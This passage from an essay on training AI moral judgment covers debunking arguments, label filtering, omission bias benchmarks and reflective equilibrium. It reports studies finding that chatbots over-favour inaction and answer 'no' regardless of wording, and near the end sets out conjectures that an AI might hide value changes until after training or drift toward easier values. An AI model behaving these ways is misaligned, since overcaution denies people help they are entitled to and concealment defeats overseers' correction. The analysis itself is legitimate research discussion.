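Here pᵢ is the model's prediction for a case, and yᵢ is 1 if the person approved and 0 if not. If the developer discards every case like Footbridge, F is 0 in all the remaining examples, so the sum is zero. That leaves λb = 0, so b is zero. The model then makes the same prediction for Footbridge as for Switch, which is 80% approval of the push.

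The debunking argument gave the developer no reason to think that pushing the man is permissible, yet discarding the class of judgments raised the model's approval of pushing him from 10% to 80%. If the developer has removed every judgment about killing by force, the model will also approve just as readily of cutting up a healthy person to save five others with the organs.

A coefficient of zero means that force makes no moral difference. Whether this is a mistake depends on which debunking argument the developer accepted. Greene's argument has that claim as a premise, so a developer who accepts his argument gets a model consistent with it. An argument from evolutionary origins supports only the claim that people would object to force whether or not it mattered morally, so it gives no more reason to set the coefficient at zero than at −1 or −3.

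A developer could try to represent suspended judgment by treating b as uncertain and averaging the model's predictions over its possible values. The penalty with λ = 1 corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over that curve gives about 76% approval of the push, and widening the standard deviation to 3 lowers it to about 66%. These averages still favour pushing, partly because the curve makes force as likely to improve a killing morally as to worsen it. If force can only count against an act, the wider curve gives about 36%, which is a verdict against pushing. The developer has no data about force in either case, so the verdict comes from an assumption about what force might mean morally.

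The model's verdict on Footbridge also depends on which other examples remain. Suppose the developer removes Footbridge but keeps ordinary cases in which someone shoves a stranger and saves nobody. If 5% of people approve of those, the model sets b to about −2.94 and predicts 17% approval in Footbridge, not far from the original 10%. The remaining cases have largely restored the verdict the developer removed. This would be a particular problem for a developer who distrusted that verdict because people extend a learned dislike of shoving to a case where it doesn't belong, since the model has now done the same.

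Down-weighting avoids the sudden change, but its effect depends on a technical setting. The table shows how predicted approval of the push varies with the weight given to each Footbridge judgment, with *a* fixed at 0.35.

| Weight of each Footbridge judgment | No penalty | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 69% |
| 0 | b is not determined by the data | 80% |

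Without a penalty, any weight above zero gives the same answer, because no other example affects b. With the penalty, a weight of about 0.035 would bring the prediction to 50%. If the penalty were ten times as strong, the same result would require a weight of about 0.35. Engineers usually choose the penalty's strength to improve accuracy on new examples, and would have no reason to think they were also deciding how much a moral judgment counts.

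### Weights that lose their effect during training

Large neural networks can behave like the model fitted without a penalty. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many new images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared.

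The reason is that these networks have enough capacity to classify every training example correctly. A network that must make some mistakes will use the weights to decide which ones to make, but here there is nothing to trade off. Training still continues, because the loss never quite reaches zero and the network can always lower it by becoming more confident. If the network's score in favour of the correct label is m, and m is fairly large, the error is about e^−m. A weight of 1/256 turns this into

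e^−m / 256 ≈ e^−(m + 5.5)

so the example has the same influence as one whose score is 5.5 higher. That is a big difference when scores are around 1 or 2, and a negligible one when they are in the hundreds. For simple linear networks, earlier researchers had proved that the final boundary between the classes depends only on where the examples lie and ignores their weights.

Regularization with a penalty on large coefficients restored part of the weights' effect, because it prevents the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't help. Byrd and Lipton found relying on the penalty unsatisfactory because a developer would have to adjust its strength to make the weights work, with no principled way to choose it. Removing some of the examples from one class, by contrast, clearly changed the network's answers, and weighting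 the remaining examples more heavily didn't undo the change.

If moral training data behaved the same way, a developer who wanted a mild correction might get none, and only removing the judgments would have a lasting effect. But later work has narrowed the original result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the effect of weighting fades once a network can separate its training examples. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps. How much they help depends on how they change the distance between the examples and the model's decision boundary, and on how well they make the training data resemble the cases the model will face.

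Developers often stop training language models early. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its answers took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically stopped after three or four. The weights should therefore have some effect on a language model trained on moral judgments for a few passes, though the effect will depend on when training stops.

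Weights also keep their effect when raters disagree. If 90 people call an act wrong and 10 do not, no single prediction can match all of their answers, and the weights affect where the model's prediction falls between them. A dataset that records only the majority verdict gives each case a single label, which a large network can learn whatever its weight. The fading effect of weights is thus another reason to store the full spread of answers.

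### Omission bias in language models

These examples assume that a moral learner's faults come from the judgments in its training data. But omission bias, the best-studied moral bias in language models, may have a different source. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models show this bias more strongly than people do.

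The first of four studies compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, set the best total outcome against a moral rule. The other nine set self-interest against the common good. In the first group, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule.

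404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma about someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. Averaging the two versions would hide that difference and make the models look simply more altruistic than people.

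Cheung and colleagues also found that most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and also against staying in it. The researchers replicated both results with everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, rewording the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

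The tendency to say "no" is an error by any moral theory, since the wording of a question is morally irrelevant. Omission bias is harder to classify because many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with this view could consistently prefer inaction in both versions of some dilemmas. A developer who treated every such preference as a bias would be training the model to take a side on whether doing harm is worse.

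### The OMIT benchmark

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers more cases and more models. It has 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether the driver should have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which the benchmark counts as omission bias.

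In the main test of eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Llama 3.1, for example, showed the bias in 49% of dilemmas at 8 billion parameters and in 11% at 70 billion. Size may not be the cause, because models in a family can also differ in their training. Five further models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates between 6% and 25%.

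These rates don't measure the share of all moral questions that a model gets wrong. Lee and colleagues began with 657 usable pairs and kept those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when told to reason as a follower of each of five ethical theories. The average rate for the eight models was 30% on the chosen dilemmas, but 17% on a random sample of all the pairs. The benchmark also codes inaction as "no" in both versions, so a model that merely tends to say "no", as Cheung and colleagues found most models do, would score as if it preferred inaction.

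The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by changing only the instructions, with these average results for the eight models:

| Instruction | Does nothing in both versions | Acts in both versions | Prefers the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
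| Answer, imagine the other version, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step halved the omission bias, but only about half of the improvement came from more consistent answers, while the rest came from a shift to a bias toward acting. Answering before reasoning made the omission bias worse, perhaps because the models then defended their first answer. The results also varied by model, since stating a principle first raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 49% to 90%.

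Changing the instructions doesn't change the model or its training data, so a large part of the measured bias depends on how someone asks the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers could change even when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If a developer removed a class of judgments and saw an improvement after testing the model with one form of question, the improvement might be due mostly to that form.

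### The stage of training to blame

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues' last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases come from. One version had only learned to predict text, its developer had fine-tuned (trained further) another as a chatbot, and other researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to say "no". Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases likely arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots.

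Centaur, which learned from the choices people made in experiments, didn't show the exaggerated biases. The chatbot learned from opinions about how a chatbot should behave. A rater may prefer a reply that advises someone to wait because they think a chatbot should be careful about urging strangers to act, without holding any view about the dilemma itself. If many raters choose this way, a model could learn to favour inaction from judgments that no moral debunking argument would identify.

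This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on three versions of one model and the developer's chatbot training changed many things at once. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found a similar pattern for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful. Versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma also showed this tendency, particularly after fine-tuning.

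Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. They took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had learned from different text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and showed different biases after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on its own examples and on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning examples did. On a measure of how well the models form separate groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03, and random grouping 0.01. Pretraining explains the pattern better than fine-tuning data does, but even its score is low, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

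The two findings can be reconciled. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on one test of whether they judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 in the direction typical of people, and OLMo scored 0.32 in the opposite direction. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of each model still scored in the same direction as before. So a model can acquire a disposition in pretraining that shows only after fine-tuning. The absence of omission bias in the pretrained Llama model therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from its pretraining text.

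*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines whether models act on their own moral judgments when they have an incentive not to. The results differed between post-training recipes, the sets of methods that developers apply after pretraining. When a recipe produced a gap between judgment and action, its later stages did little to change the size of the gap. A developer could therefore improve a model's answers about what is right without changing what it does. The paper notes that nobody has yet directly tested whether pretraining causes the gap, which would require applying one recipe to models that differ only in their pretraining.

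### Whether filtering human judgments would reach these biases

A label filter may cover little of what a model learns about morality, as Delphi shows. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on a version of T5-11B, one of the models in which Itzhak and colleagues traced biases mainly to pretraining. Removing every judgment about punishment from Delphi's dataset would not remove what the earlier model had learned about punishment from stories, news and arguments. That earlier learning could supply the answer wherever the remaining labels left a gap. The two-feature model filled its gap with zero, but a language model may fill it with the attitude the developer was trying to remove.

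Filtering should work best when a bias comes from identifiable moral labels and the model has learned little about the subject elsewhere. For example, a developer might train a small model from scratch to predict Moral Machine answers and leave out the questions about social status. The model would then have no other source for a preference for high-status people. Current language models are in nearly the opposite position, because they also learn about social status from much of their other training text.

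Filtering people's moral verdicts looks hopeless as a way to remove the tendency to say "no", because people show it only slightly. The same goes for any bias that comes from raters' views about good chatbot replies or from other models' labels. Omission bias is a mixed case, since people have it, but the evidence from Centaur suggests that the stronger form in chatbots has another source. Dolan quotes one of the researchers, Maximilian Maier, as saying that people's ratings of replies are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases" and that developers also need systematic tests for inconsistent answers.

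A developer who found the responsible stage would still have to decide whether to intervene. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing cognitive biases from a model requires an ethical choice about which ones to keep, and suggests keeping those that work well in the world. As with Gigerenzer's simple rules, the developer would first have to decide what counts as working well in ethics. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the developer can't work this out from people's behaviour alone.

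Before relying on the removal of a class, a developer can at least test its effects by training the model with and without the class, from the same pretrained starting point, and comparing the answers to several wordings of each question. Each version also needs several training runs. Itzhak and colleagues found that some bias scores went from near zero to much higher when they changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters. With a single pair of runs, a developer could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the filter. The test should also include cases outside the discarded class, such as the organ transplant in the example above, because developers are least likely to look for effects there.

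## Alternatives to discarding a whole class of judgments

When a developer removes a class of judgments, the model still answers questions about the subject, using whatever it learned elsewhere. Developers can also respond to evidence that the judgments are unreliable without discarding the whole class. Some procedures correct or replace individual judgments before training. Others let a system keep a suspect judgment but limit the actions it can base on that judgment.

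### Collective reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually treat reflective equilibrium as a method for one person. Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version for governments that have to regulate a new technology while people disagree about it. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Survey a large and representative group of people about the relevant cases.
2. Screen the answers for known sources of error.
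3. Ask deliberators, such as policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public, to compare each remaining judgment with the leading ethical theories and with accepted principles.
4. Let a judgment shape policy if several theories support it, and reject it if most of them oppose it, however popular it is.

Screening means checking that the answers don't depend on the order or wording of the questions, that participants understand the case and that they have time to think. Savulescu and colleagues would also compare what people say with what they do. They cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. (Women who choose to be tested may differ from those who answer surveys, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported her preferences.)

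Debunking evidence can eliminate a judgment at the second step. But a judgment that passes this screening despite a doubtful evolutionary history can still shape policy if enough theories support it. This is consistent with Kahane's point that a belief may have support other than the process that first produced it. The deliberators want a policy that people can accept and don't need to settle which theory is true, so they don't revise the theories to fit people's judgments.

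The main weakness is that theories often disagree about exactly the judgments in dispute, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for such cases. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) says it is still unclear how to decide whether to modify the theory or the intuition.

One of Savulescu's examples shows how much freedom this leaves. In a survey about ventilators, the public strongly favoured younger patients, even when, say, a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years. Utilitarianism doesn't support this preference, since the benefit is the same. He suggests that the younger person deserves more because they have had less life so far. That may be a good reason, but if deliberators can add a principle whenever the first ones fail to support a popular judgment, they will rarely have to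 reject one.

### The Moral Machine preferences under three theories

Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to some of the Moral Machine preferences. Participants in that study were unrepresentative because they chose to take part and most were young men. However, about 490,000 of them gave details such as their age, education and religion, and none of the six recorded characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. People who relied on pictures of the crash also answered much like those who relied on the text. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the preferences are robust, whereas Königs would heavily discount all intuitions about such crashes.

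They also hold that agreement across cultures supports an intuition, provided nobody has shown it to be biased. But such agreement can't rule out an evolved bias that every group shares.

The choice of survey questions can also hide a bias. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that the Moral Machine's designers left race out of the scenarios. The data therefore understate people's prejudices, and the designers made an ethical decision before anyone answered.

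For the third step, Savulescu and colleagues consult utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism. In their version of Kantian ethics, everyone has equal dignity and nobody may sacrifice one person's rights for the good of others. A German government commission took this position when it prohibited driverless cars from distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. In their simplified version of contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they didn't know which person in the case they would be. If one person is in danger in one place and five in another, a rule of saving the five gives each chooser a 5/6 chance of survival, whereas tossing a coin gives them 1/2.

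| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Opposes, on a strict reading | Supports | Supports | Keep |
| Young over old | Opposes | Supports | Supports for large differences in age | Perhaps keep for large differences |
| Females over males | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Reject |
| Non-disabled over disabled (from a separate survey) | Opposes | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Depends on its severity | Needs more evidence |

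The preference for saving more lives survives even though the Kantian view opposes it. In a separate survey, 107 of 109 people chose to save five rather than toss a coin. The result for age draws on a finding that people favoured an infant with a much longer life ahead, but tended to toss a coin when one person would live 40 years and the other 41.

A developer could use the same table to remove the influence of sex from a dataset and keep the influence of numbers. But the table omits the strongest preference in the data, for humans over animals. Kantians would probably support that preference, but many utilitarians would reject it when it rests on species alone. A contractualist's answer depends on whether the people choosing the rule might turn out to be animals. Savulescu and colleagues say that later generations may regard this preference as a prejudice, but a developer can't use their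 procedure to decide how to treat it now.

### Whether judgments need screening first

The screening step comes from John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium famous. He wanted the method to start from considered judgments, which people make when they know the facts, are impartial and have tried to overcome their prejudices. Some critics think this filter is too weak and want a more reliable test of which judgments to admit. In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) argue that the method can produce reasonable commitments without such a test, and that it is more plausible if Rawls's filter is dropped too.

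Admitting judgments without filtering them first should appeal to anyone who worries about debunking. A filter is applied before anyone has compared the judgments with each other, so it may exclude one that would have fit well with the rest. For example, a worker who is angry about an insult may not be impartial, but may have noticed a wrong that calm observers missed. Without a filter, the worker's judgment enters the process and stays if the others support it.

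This works best when someone can keep revising everything. The collective version has fewer opportunities to catch a bad judgment, because its deliberators go through the steps only a limited number of times and don't revise the theories. A model in training doesn't deliberate about its labels. If order or wording affected many of the labels, training would pass that effect on to the model, so a developer still has a reason to check for it.

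### Idealised judgments

Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, respectively a neuroscientist, a philosopher and a computer scientist, propose correcting people's judgments instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. In *Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024), they suggest that an AI system could predict what people would judge if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. One of their examples is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. The procedure is roughly as follows:

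1. Ask people which facts about patients should matter and which shouldn't.
2. Show each person many pairs of patients and record their choices.
3. Fit a model of each person's choices, with a weight for every fact.
4. Correct each model for that person's mistakes.
5. Combine the corrected models.

Suppose that one rater's choices fit the formula

score = D + 2G

where D is 1 if the patient has dependent children and G is 1 if the patient belongs to the rater's own ethnic group. (This example is invented.) If the rater said at the first step that ethnicity shouldn't matter, the developer can set the weight on G to zero. The rater's concern for dependent children stays in the model, whereas discarding her choices would have lost it.

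The developer has to estimate the bias before removing it. Suppose that 80% of patients from the rater's group have dependent children, compared with 20% of the others, and that the two groups are equally large. A developer who deleted ethnicity from the data and fitted the scores to D alone would get a weight of 1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.2. Having children would count for more than twice as much as it should, because its weight would include part of the ethnic bias. If the developer instead fitted the weights on D and ethnicity together, then set the ethnicity weight to zero, the weight on D would stay at 1.

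The correction is less straightforward when people judge a single act instead of comparing two patients. In Greene's experiments, for example, 31% of people approved of the push and 59% approved of the nearby trapdoor. If the model has a feature for "uses force", it predicts 59% approval for both acts once that feature's weight is set to zero. If it has a feature for "uses a machine" instead, zeroing that weight makes it predict 31% for both. The two models fit the original answers equally well, so the corrected verdict depends on which act the programmer treated as normal.

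Other corrections need new evidence. To find out what people would think if they knew more, researchers can give a sample of raters more information and see how their answers change. But an evolutionary explanation of a judgment often doesn't identify any fact about the case that the rater should have ignored. For example, if natural selection explains why people think pain is bad, the only feature researchers could set to zero is the pain itself.

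The proposal's main weakness is that someone has to decide which influences are mistakes. Raters' own answers at the first step help with that decision, but trusting those answers over the raters' choices is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Ethicists as labellers

A developer could collect judgments from experts instead of correcting those of ordinary people. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a system called GenEth that learns a principle from ethicists' intuitions. For each case, an ethicist scores how far each available action satisfies or violates certain duties and says which action is preferable. A learning program then searches for a general principle that gives the same preferences.

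For instance, an ethicist might score accepting a patient's refusal of treatment as +2 for respecting autonomy and −1 for preventing harm, and challenging it as −1 and +1. If she would accept this refusal but challenge one where the harm is severe, the program looks for a rule that separates the two cases, such as a limit on how much harm autonomy can outweigh. A suspect public judgment has influence only if the ethicists share it.

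Kim and colleagues call relying on ethicists' intuitions one of the better attempts to avoid inferring what is right from what people happen to think, but they consider two possible justifications for it and reject both. The first is that ethicists' intuitions tend to match valid moral principles. They answer that nobody can check this without already knowing which principles are valid, and that someone who knew them could use them directly. They add that ethicists often disagree and that research has found their intuitions much like other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgments too.

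The other justification comes from Ross, who thought that careful people can perceive moral truths somewhat as they perceive truths of logic. Kim and colleagues object that such truths are mysterious and that thoughtful experts still disagree about them.

Their reply to the first justification goes too far. People often check an expert's reliability without a complete theory of the subject, by testing the expert on undisputed cases. An ethicist whose verdict on the same case changed with the day of the week would fail such a test under any moral theory. A developer who knows a few valid principles also still needs to know how to balance them against each other, and the labels might help. The objection that ethicists do no better than other people is more damaging, because it removes the reason for consulting them.

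Ethicists may even do worse than the public in some respects. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that public opinion is a better source of judgments about cases because commitment to principles hasn't tainted it. For example, a philosopher who has spent a career defending utilitarianism knows which answer to Footbridge her theory requires. A few hundred ethicists would also have less varied experience than a large sample of the public, although they might be better at noticing that two cases differ.

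Kim and colleagues would start from principles instead. They propose three, which concern whether everyone could act for the same reason, whether an act maximizes utility, and whether it respects autonomy. They would use observation only to find out whether an act satisfies these principles. A debunker could ask why people find the principles plausible, just as with judgments about particular cases.

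### Labels from a model's own coherence

A newer method does without human labellers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, use an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to make a language model produce its own moral labels. The model has finished its first stage of training, on ordinary text, but has had no further training as a chatbot. The algorithm looks for the set of labels with the highest score, which is roughly

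Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from its case xᵢ and the rest of the labels. The penalty applies to sets with labels that contradict each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Trying every set would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels and proposes one change at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it escape a poor starting point. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

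Alizadeh and colleagues tested four models on 2,024 examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi. The models' labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time. They also used ETHICS, a set of questions covering several ethical theories. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the smallest version of Llama 3.1 from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about utilitarianism. Fine-tuning a model on its own labels usually worked about as well as fine-tuning it on people's labels.

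Like Delphi's score, these figures measure only agreement with people, so the procedure removes human labels from one stage of training but keeps human judgment as the standard of success. If a model can reproduce people's answers without seeing them, it must have learned similar attitudes from its training text. Off-track processes would have influenced the people who wrote that text too.

The strongest evidence that coherence might correct some biases comes from a test of 8,094 statements about whether various groups have human rights. The original models were wrong about 12% of the time, their chatbot versions about 10%, and the coherent labels 4.1%. This may be because the test applies the same 38 rights to 213 groups. If a model labels a right as true for most groups, coherence pushes it toward the same label for the others. Some statements also concern the present, such as "women have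 the right to equal pay", so a model that labeled one false because the group is in fact denied that right might have been counted as biased.

When a judgment conflicts with the others, the algorithm will tend to replace it with one that fits. This would help if most of the judgments were sound. But a model trained only on the newspapers of a segregated society could probably predict segregationist verdicts easily from one another. A label condemning segregation would conflict with those verdicts, so the algorithm would tend to replace it.

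### More consistent answers without better judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, gives another reason for caution about self-generated standards. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small language model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that two duties conflicted in each. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared them in pairs, and its own preferences determined the reward.

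The training made the model more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas from another source, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its advice also became much more direct. But other results stayed the same or became worse:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
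| Accepts a questionable assumption in the user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Adding four chosen examples to the original model's instructions made it even more consistent, with 2.1% of verdicts depending on order. With these examples, it accepted questionable assumptions in 29.0% of cases.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model and ran each version of the training once. They rewarded the quality of arguments, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues look for coherence across many labels, so the results don't refute that method. But the results show that a model can stop responding to one irrelevant feature, the order of the options, without judging better in other ways. A developer who used consistency to choose between training methods could therefore choose the wrong one.

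### Three uses of a debunking argument

The procedures so far mostly deal with judgments before or during training. Dale and Saad also consider what happens when a capable AI system can assess debunking arguments for itself. They start with three effects that a debunking argument could have on the values a developer wants the system to follow:

- It could act as a filter that removes some values.
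- It could shift the relative weights of the values that remain.
- It could make developers consider moral views that they had dismissed as too implausible.

The third effect is that losing confidence in one view can make a developer consider another view it had ignored. Suppose a developer gives view A a probability of 90%, view B 8% and view C 2%, and ignores any view below 5%. A debunking argument then reduces the support for A by a factor of nine. The ratio becomes 10 : 8 : 2, so the probabilities are now 50%, 40% and 10%. C is now above the 5% threshold, although nothing new supports it.

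What the developer should do next depends on how to act under moral uncertainty. According to a theory called My Favourite Theory, the developer should follow the most probable view, which is still A, so the argument doesn't change the decision. Another approach is to weight the stakes under each view by that view's probability, in which case B and C may together outweigh A. Dale and Saad note that this second approach is difficult because there is no agreed way to compare stakes across theories.

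Debunking could also affect whose judgments count. Dale and Saad suggest that developers might exclude people whose preferences come almost entirely from debunked beliefs about outsiders. But excluding a rater would lose their sound judgments on other subjects, so correcting particular judgments seems better where possible. Debunking could also be a reason to consider interests that people now exclude. For example, people may be unjustified in refusing to consider the interests of digital minds if they refuse only because their ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any.

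### Removing the arguments from the training data

A developer who fears that debunking arguments could destabilize a system's values might try to keep the system from learning them. Dale and Saad think this would fail. The arguments depend on claims about evolution and general principles about evidence, and both appear in so many forms throughout a large dataset that it would be hard to find them all and even harder to confirm that none remained.

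Removing the principles could also damage the system's reasoning elsewhere, because the idea that a belief loses support if it comes from an unreliable source applies to faulty thermometers and bribed witnesses as well as moral intuitions. Stopping the system from reasoning about sentences that contain the word "evolutionary" would be no better, since a capable system could state the argument in other words.

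Even if developers succeed in removing the arguments, a system with internet access could find them later or work them out itself. It might also notice the gap and infer that its developers hid them because the arguments would justify changing its values.

### A system that meets the arguments later

If a system first meets debunking arguments after its developers have finished testing it, its values could change when nobody expects it. The obvious remedy is to include the arguments in training. But Dale and Saad think it would be dangerous to teach a system to accept all of them and ineffective to teach it to ignore them all. That leaves training it to respond to some and not others, which could go wrong in several ways:

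- The system might generalize badly. After learning to give up speciesism because tribalism causes it, it might also give up the belief that friends and family matter.
- It might hide a change in its values until after training, as a child with religious doubts might keep quiet until she leaves home.
- It might seek out arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy.
- It might accept a series of small changes that are harmless one at a time but not together.
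- It might apply the argument to itself. Its developers would have given it certain values whether or not those values were correct, so it could conclude that its own values are unjustified.

Dale and Saad offer no experiments to support these conjectures. The last is the most philosophically interesting because it follows directly from the form of a debunking argument. A system might reply, as McKay's opponents do on behalf of humans, that it has since found good reasons for its values. But its training may also have determined which reasons seem good to it.

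Ordinary training methods offer limited help. A developer could reward good responses to debunking arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response is and often don't say what anyone should do differently. Dale and Saad therefore think it would be better to train a system to ask a human for approval before any high-stakes action. This doesn't require the developer to know which arguments are sound.

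Developers can also give a model written guidance about how to treat its intuitions. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions with the humility it would bring to open empirical questions, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is close to reflective equilibrium and contrary to Singer's advice to forget particular judgments. In practice, Anthropic wants Claude to stay close to norms that most people share, and to treat a serious conflict with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. An intuition therefore counts as evidence even when nobody can justify it. But the same caution protects widely shared mistakes, and written guidance doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.

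### The case for updating too little

Dale and Saad defend this kind of caution with an argument about risk. They think that if a system must make mistakes about debunking arguments, it should change its values too little rather than too much:

1. Responding correctly to a debunking argument wouldn't make an otherwise dangerous AI system safe.
2. Responding incorrectly could make almost any powerful system dangerous, even if it would otherwise have been safe.
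3. So excessive changes are worse than insufficient ones.

They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead. The child must avoid goals that would destroy her future, but she can make many lesser mistakes as long as she eventually overcomes them. By the same reasoning, if a system keeps a mistaken human value, people have time to correct it, but if it wrongly concludes that human lives don't matter, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

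For this reason, they want a system's values to resist debunking arguments by default while remaining open to correction by humans.

### When the inherited judgment is the grave error

The first premise seems false where the inherited judgment is itself the source of danger. A powerful AI system in 1750 that had learned its morality from respectable opinion in a slave-owning society would organize the slave trade more efficiently, track down people who escaped and write persuasive defences of the practice. The danger would come from the judgment that enslaved people matter less, so a debunking argument that persuaded the system to drop that judgment would make it much less dangerous.

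Human oversight would help little, because the overseers would be slave owners who saw nothing to correct. Savulescu and colleagues list other errors that were once almost as widespread, including beliefs about the subordinate role of women and the treatment of heretics. The same problem could arise now if animals or future digital minds matter far more than most people think, because a system that followed common opinion could help people harm them on an enormous scale.

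Dale and Saad partly anticipate this. They accept that if human values are badly wrong, aligning AI systems with them would probably cause a moral catastrophe, but say the catastrophe might be no worse than what people already cause by acting on those values. That would be true of a system that only replaced human workers, but it is less convincing for one that made harm easier to do or existing institutions much harder to change.

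A rough calculation shows what the asymmetry depends on. Let q be the probability that an inherited judgment is wrong, h the harm per year from following it if so, and T the number of years before someone corrects it. Let D be the harm from abandoning the judgment if it was right. Keeping it is the better choice when

q · h · T < (1 − q) · D

Suppose q is 0.3 and h is 1. If D is 100, keeping the judgment is better as long as someone corrects a mistake within about 233 years. If D is 10, the limit falls to about 23 years. If abandoning the judgment could lead to human extinction, D is so large that keeping the judgment is better for almost any realistic T.

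The case for caution is stronger when a change in values could lead to something irreversible. A system that gave animals more weight in its farming advice could be mistaken, but people could reject the advice. A system that acted on the same value by shutting down food production would be far more dangerous. Dale and Saad's argument therefore supports limiting what a system does more than it supports keeping its moral views fixed.

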